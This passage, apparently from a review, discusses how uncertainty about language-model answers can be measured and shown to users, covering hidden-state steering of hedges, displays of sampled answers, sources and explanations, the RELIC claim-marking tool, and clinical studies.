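The effect was much weaker in the medical experiment, where people agreed with 73% of the replies that had a first-person hedge. Those replies came with links, and the questions were hard to answer without help, so people may have had little else to base their answers on. The same phrase may almost stop people from relying on an answer in one setting and barely change their behaviour in another.

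### Making a model sound as unsure as it is

A model's hedges, like confidence stated as a percentage, may not match how much its answers vary in meaning. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found only a moderate correlation between how doubtful a model's answers sounded and their semantic entropy. The correlation averaged 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.28 for Mistral 7B. They then changed the model's hidden states to bring the two measures closer together.

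To find what makes a model sound doubtful, they first prompted it to express its uncertainty, sampled several answers to each question, and had a larger Llama model score how doubtful each answer sounded. They took the questions with the most and the least doubtful answers and recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of each question. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states gives a direction, r, at each layer. Adding a multiple of r to the hidden states made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. The directions from three question sets were similar, so a direction found with one set also worked on the others.

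To match the model's tone to its semantic entropy, the program changes each hidden state h to

h + α · r, where α = semantic entropy − expressed doubt.

The method first rescales the entropy to make it comparable with the doubt score, and keeps α between zero and a maximum. If a question has an entropy of 0.8 on this scale and the model's answers have a doubt score of 0.1, α is 0.7, and the model will sound less sure. If the answers already sound more doubtful than their entropy warrants, α is zero, so the method can add doubt but not remove it.

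Ji and colleagues tested the method on three sets of short factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its doubt score was below a cut-off. These are the averages, as shares of all questions:

| Model | Confident errors, before | After | All errors, after | Refusals, before | After | Right answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 25.7% | 19.1% | 27.9% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
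| Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 29.1% | 35.4% | 7.8% | 21.2% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 16.2% | 22.1% | 35.7% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% | 23.5% | 27.0% | 6.1% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 62.9% |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average. All errors were confident before the change, so the table also shows how many were removed and how many were hedged. For Llama 3.1 8B, errors of any kind fell by 6.7 points, and another 3.4 points of errors were still made but hedged. Across the four models, slightly more than half of the improvement came from answering less often. This is ordinary abstention, which a threshold on semantic entropy could also provide. The extra refusals replaced far more wrong answers than right ones.

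Part of the effect does not depend on the direction. When Ji and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states in random directions, confident errors on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the doubt direction reduced them to 19.0%. The difference was much larger on Natural Questions, where random directions reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2% and the doubt direction reduced them to 26.2%.

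The method also inherits the faults of semantic entropy. When the model repeats an error in every sample, the reply sounds as confident as before. The method can also make the model refuse a question it would have answered correctly. Ji and colleagues attribute these refusals to false alarms caused by extra details in the samples. They did not test the new replies on people, so it is unknown whether the added hedges would improve anyone's judgment. Results from the random hedges in the medical experiment suggest that they would help somewhat.

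### Letting people see the disagreement

A system can show several of the answers it sampled instead of a hedge. Researchers tested this with 252 people in the United States and Britain, who read passages by ChatGPT about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, and the wrong passages named Germany. Each person gave their own answer first, then read one, two or three passages and answered again.

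When all the passages agreed, nearly everyone believed them. Of the 57 people whose first answer differed from the passages, 54 switched, including 18 of the 19 who had started with the right answer and then read only wrong passages. Seeing three samples did not protect people from a consistent error, since eight of the nine people who read three matching wrong passages gave up a right answer.

When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, fewer people switched. But people followed the majority about equally often whether it was right (27 of 38) or wrong (11 of 16). The disagreement made them more cautious but didn't help them tell which answer was right. With only 16 people in the smaller group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

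People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable, but they scored better on questions about what they had read, once the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct. Several said the conflict had made them stop and think. Comprehension improved with two passages but not with three, perhaps because a third lets readers go with the majority instead of thinking it through. All of this comes from a single question about Nobel prizes, so it is weak evidence about how many answers a system should show.

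### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Assistants usually give reasons with their answers, and these reasons may counteract a warning. Kim also led a later experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which 308 people each answered eight hard questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

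| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Accuracy is near the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a good uncertainty signal should do. The sources were real and mostly relevant, and broken or invented links would presumably not have helped.

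Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but by the population figures given with it, the share was closer to half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. People can therefore use inconsistency as a warning even if no program points it out. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not put them there on purpose, so the three questions may have differed in other ways too.

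These contradictions were also within a single reply. A user who sees only one of several resampled answers can't tell how it differs from the others, so an interface has to show the differences.

### Marking the doubtful parts of a text

For longer answers, the interface can mark individual claims. Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) built *RELIC*, a tool that compares a text with further samples from the same model. It splits the text into claims and uses an entailment model to count how many samples support each one. It also highlights doubtful keywords, such as a birthplace. When the user clicks on a keyword, the tool lists the alternatives in the other samples and the sentences they came from. The user can then edit the text and see how the support changes.

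Before building their tool, Cheng and colleagues watched five people look for facts in text from a language model. All five were encouraged to generate several versions and compare them, and they did, but they found it tiring. One said that even with ten samples they would look at only three. Most also tried the token probabilities that the interface could display, but found them hard to interpret, because a low probability might only mean that the model could have said "football player" instead of "footballer".

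Ten other people then used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. They rated the tool 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use, but only 4.6 for how confident they felt using it. The study had no comparison group and did not report how many errors people found or how many true statements they deleted. It provides evidence that people like the tool and can use it, but doesn't show whether it helps them judge answers better.

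How the participants used the marks is more informative than the ratings. Some deleted claims that most samples neither supported nor contradicted, while others kept them if they were minor details. One accepted a claim because it made sense to him, even though no other sample supported it. Others made doubtful claims vaguer, changing "2007" to "2000s" or a town to the state of Massachusetts, because all the alternatives fell within that decade or state. A single score for the whole text would not have allowed this sensible use of partial agreement.

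Another participant enjoyed editing the text until all the orange bars had turned blue. The colours only show agreement with the other samples, so someone who edits to change them may replace a true statement found in few samples with a false one found in many. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee truth, and one participant asked for outside evidence for that reason.

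### Numbers, colours or words

A number is more precise than a hedge, but Kim and colleagues note in their medical study that even experts often misread numerical and visual expressions of uncertainty. A semantic entropy of 0.90 nats would mean nothing to most readers. "Six of ten answers agreed" is easier to understand and literally true. But people may read "ten of ten" as a 100% chance of being right, when in some tests at least a quarter of the unanimous answers were wrong.

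A confidence percentage for the whole answer doesn't show which sentences to doubt. Abbasli and colleagues propose a percentage for each claim, so that a user can accept the likely claims and look up the rest or pass them to an expert. They tested whether the percentages were accurate but not whether people used them well.

Alternative answers give the reader more information than a percentage does. A reader who sees "1998" next to "1 October 1998" can tell that the warning was a false alarm, while a colour or a hedge would show only that something was uncertain. Comparing answers takes more work, however, and is practical only if the interface highlights the part that differs. The best display may therefore be a mark that opens to show the alternatives, as in RELIC, but none of these studies compared the different displays on the same questions with the same score.

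### When an answer carries no warning

When some answers carry warnings, users may assume the system has checked the others. One participant in the medical experiment wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

The results give only slight support to this worry. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, people in the group with impersonal hedges got 32.8% right, almost the same as people who never saw a hedge (33.0%). The group with first-person hedges did better, at 43.6%. But the hedges were random, so people had no reason to think an answer without one was safer. With a score that works, people would learn to trust unmarked answers more, and on average they would be right to. They would also be more exposed to errors the model makes consistently, which get no warning.

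Whether that leaves them worse off depends on how much they used to check. If the system in the earlier example with 1,000 questions marked its 300 least certain answers instead of withholding them, a user who checked only the marked answers would catch 195 of the 300 errors. A user who previously checked a quarter of all answers at random would have caught about 75, so the warnings help them catch about 120 more errors with only 50 more checks. For a user who previously checked 80% and caught about 240, the warnings save 500 checks but let through about 45 more errors.

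Most people seem to be closer to the first user. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. A doctor, lawyer or journalist who is supposed to verify everything is closer to the second. A warning system could make their work less reliable if it persuaded them to stop verifying everything. The highlighting in RELIC had a mild version of this effect. One participant said it took nearly all their attention, so they ignored the list of claims they could have used to check the rest of the text.

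### What doctors do with the answers

Researchers often recommend uncertainty scores for medicine, where mistakes are serious. But the medical tests described earlier, on biomedical questions and long answers about health, measured whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, not what clinicians decide. Kim and colleagues measured decisions, but their participants were members of the public and the hedges were random.

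Good error detection might not lead to better decisions. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model did not diagnose significantly more accurately than those without it, although the model alone was 90% accurate. If doctors ignore a model that is usually right, warning them too often would worsen this underreliance. A low uncertainty score could in principle help by showing them when to take the model seriously, but the trial did not test this.

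Artsi and colleagues also describe an evaluation of 100 emergency-department discharge summaries written by GPT-4. Of these, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Marking doubtful claims might catch some of the inventions but not the omissions, which leave no text to mark. In principle, a program could look for omissions by checking other samples for facts missing from the displayed one. RELIC doesn't do this, and Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work.

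A doctor who asks the same question twice may see the answer change. In another study that Artsi and colleagues describe, researchers asked GPT-4 to find dangerous drug combinations in patients' medication lists, and its output varied when they repeated a query. GPT-4 also found only 80 clinically relevant interactions, compared with 280 for the standard method. Repeating the query will not reveal an interaction that the model misses every time.

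### Signals in everyday assistants

Kim and colleagues report that AI search engines included hedges in their replies by 2024, and that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini increasingly linked to sources by 2025. Neither hedges nor links are resampling signals, because a model can write "I'm not sure" without anyone having compared its answers, and a link shows where a claim might be checked but doesn't show how often the model would repeat it.

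Users seldom do the resampling themselves. All ten participants in the RELIC study said they would never deliberately ask ChatGPT the same question several times to compare the answers. A developer would have to resample for them, which takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. The developer would then have to show users the uncertainty, which may make them less willing to use the product. Semantic entropy probes, which estimate the score from a single pass, would avoid most of the extra computation, but developers would still have a commercial reason not to show the result.
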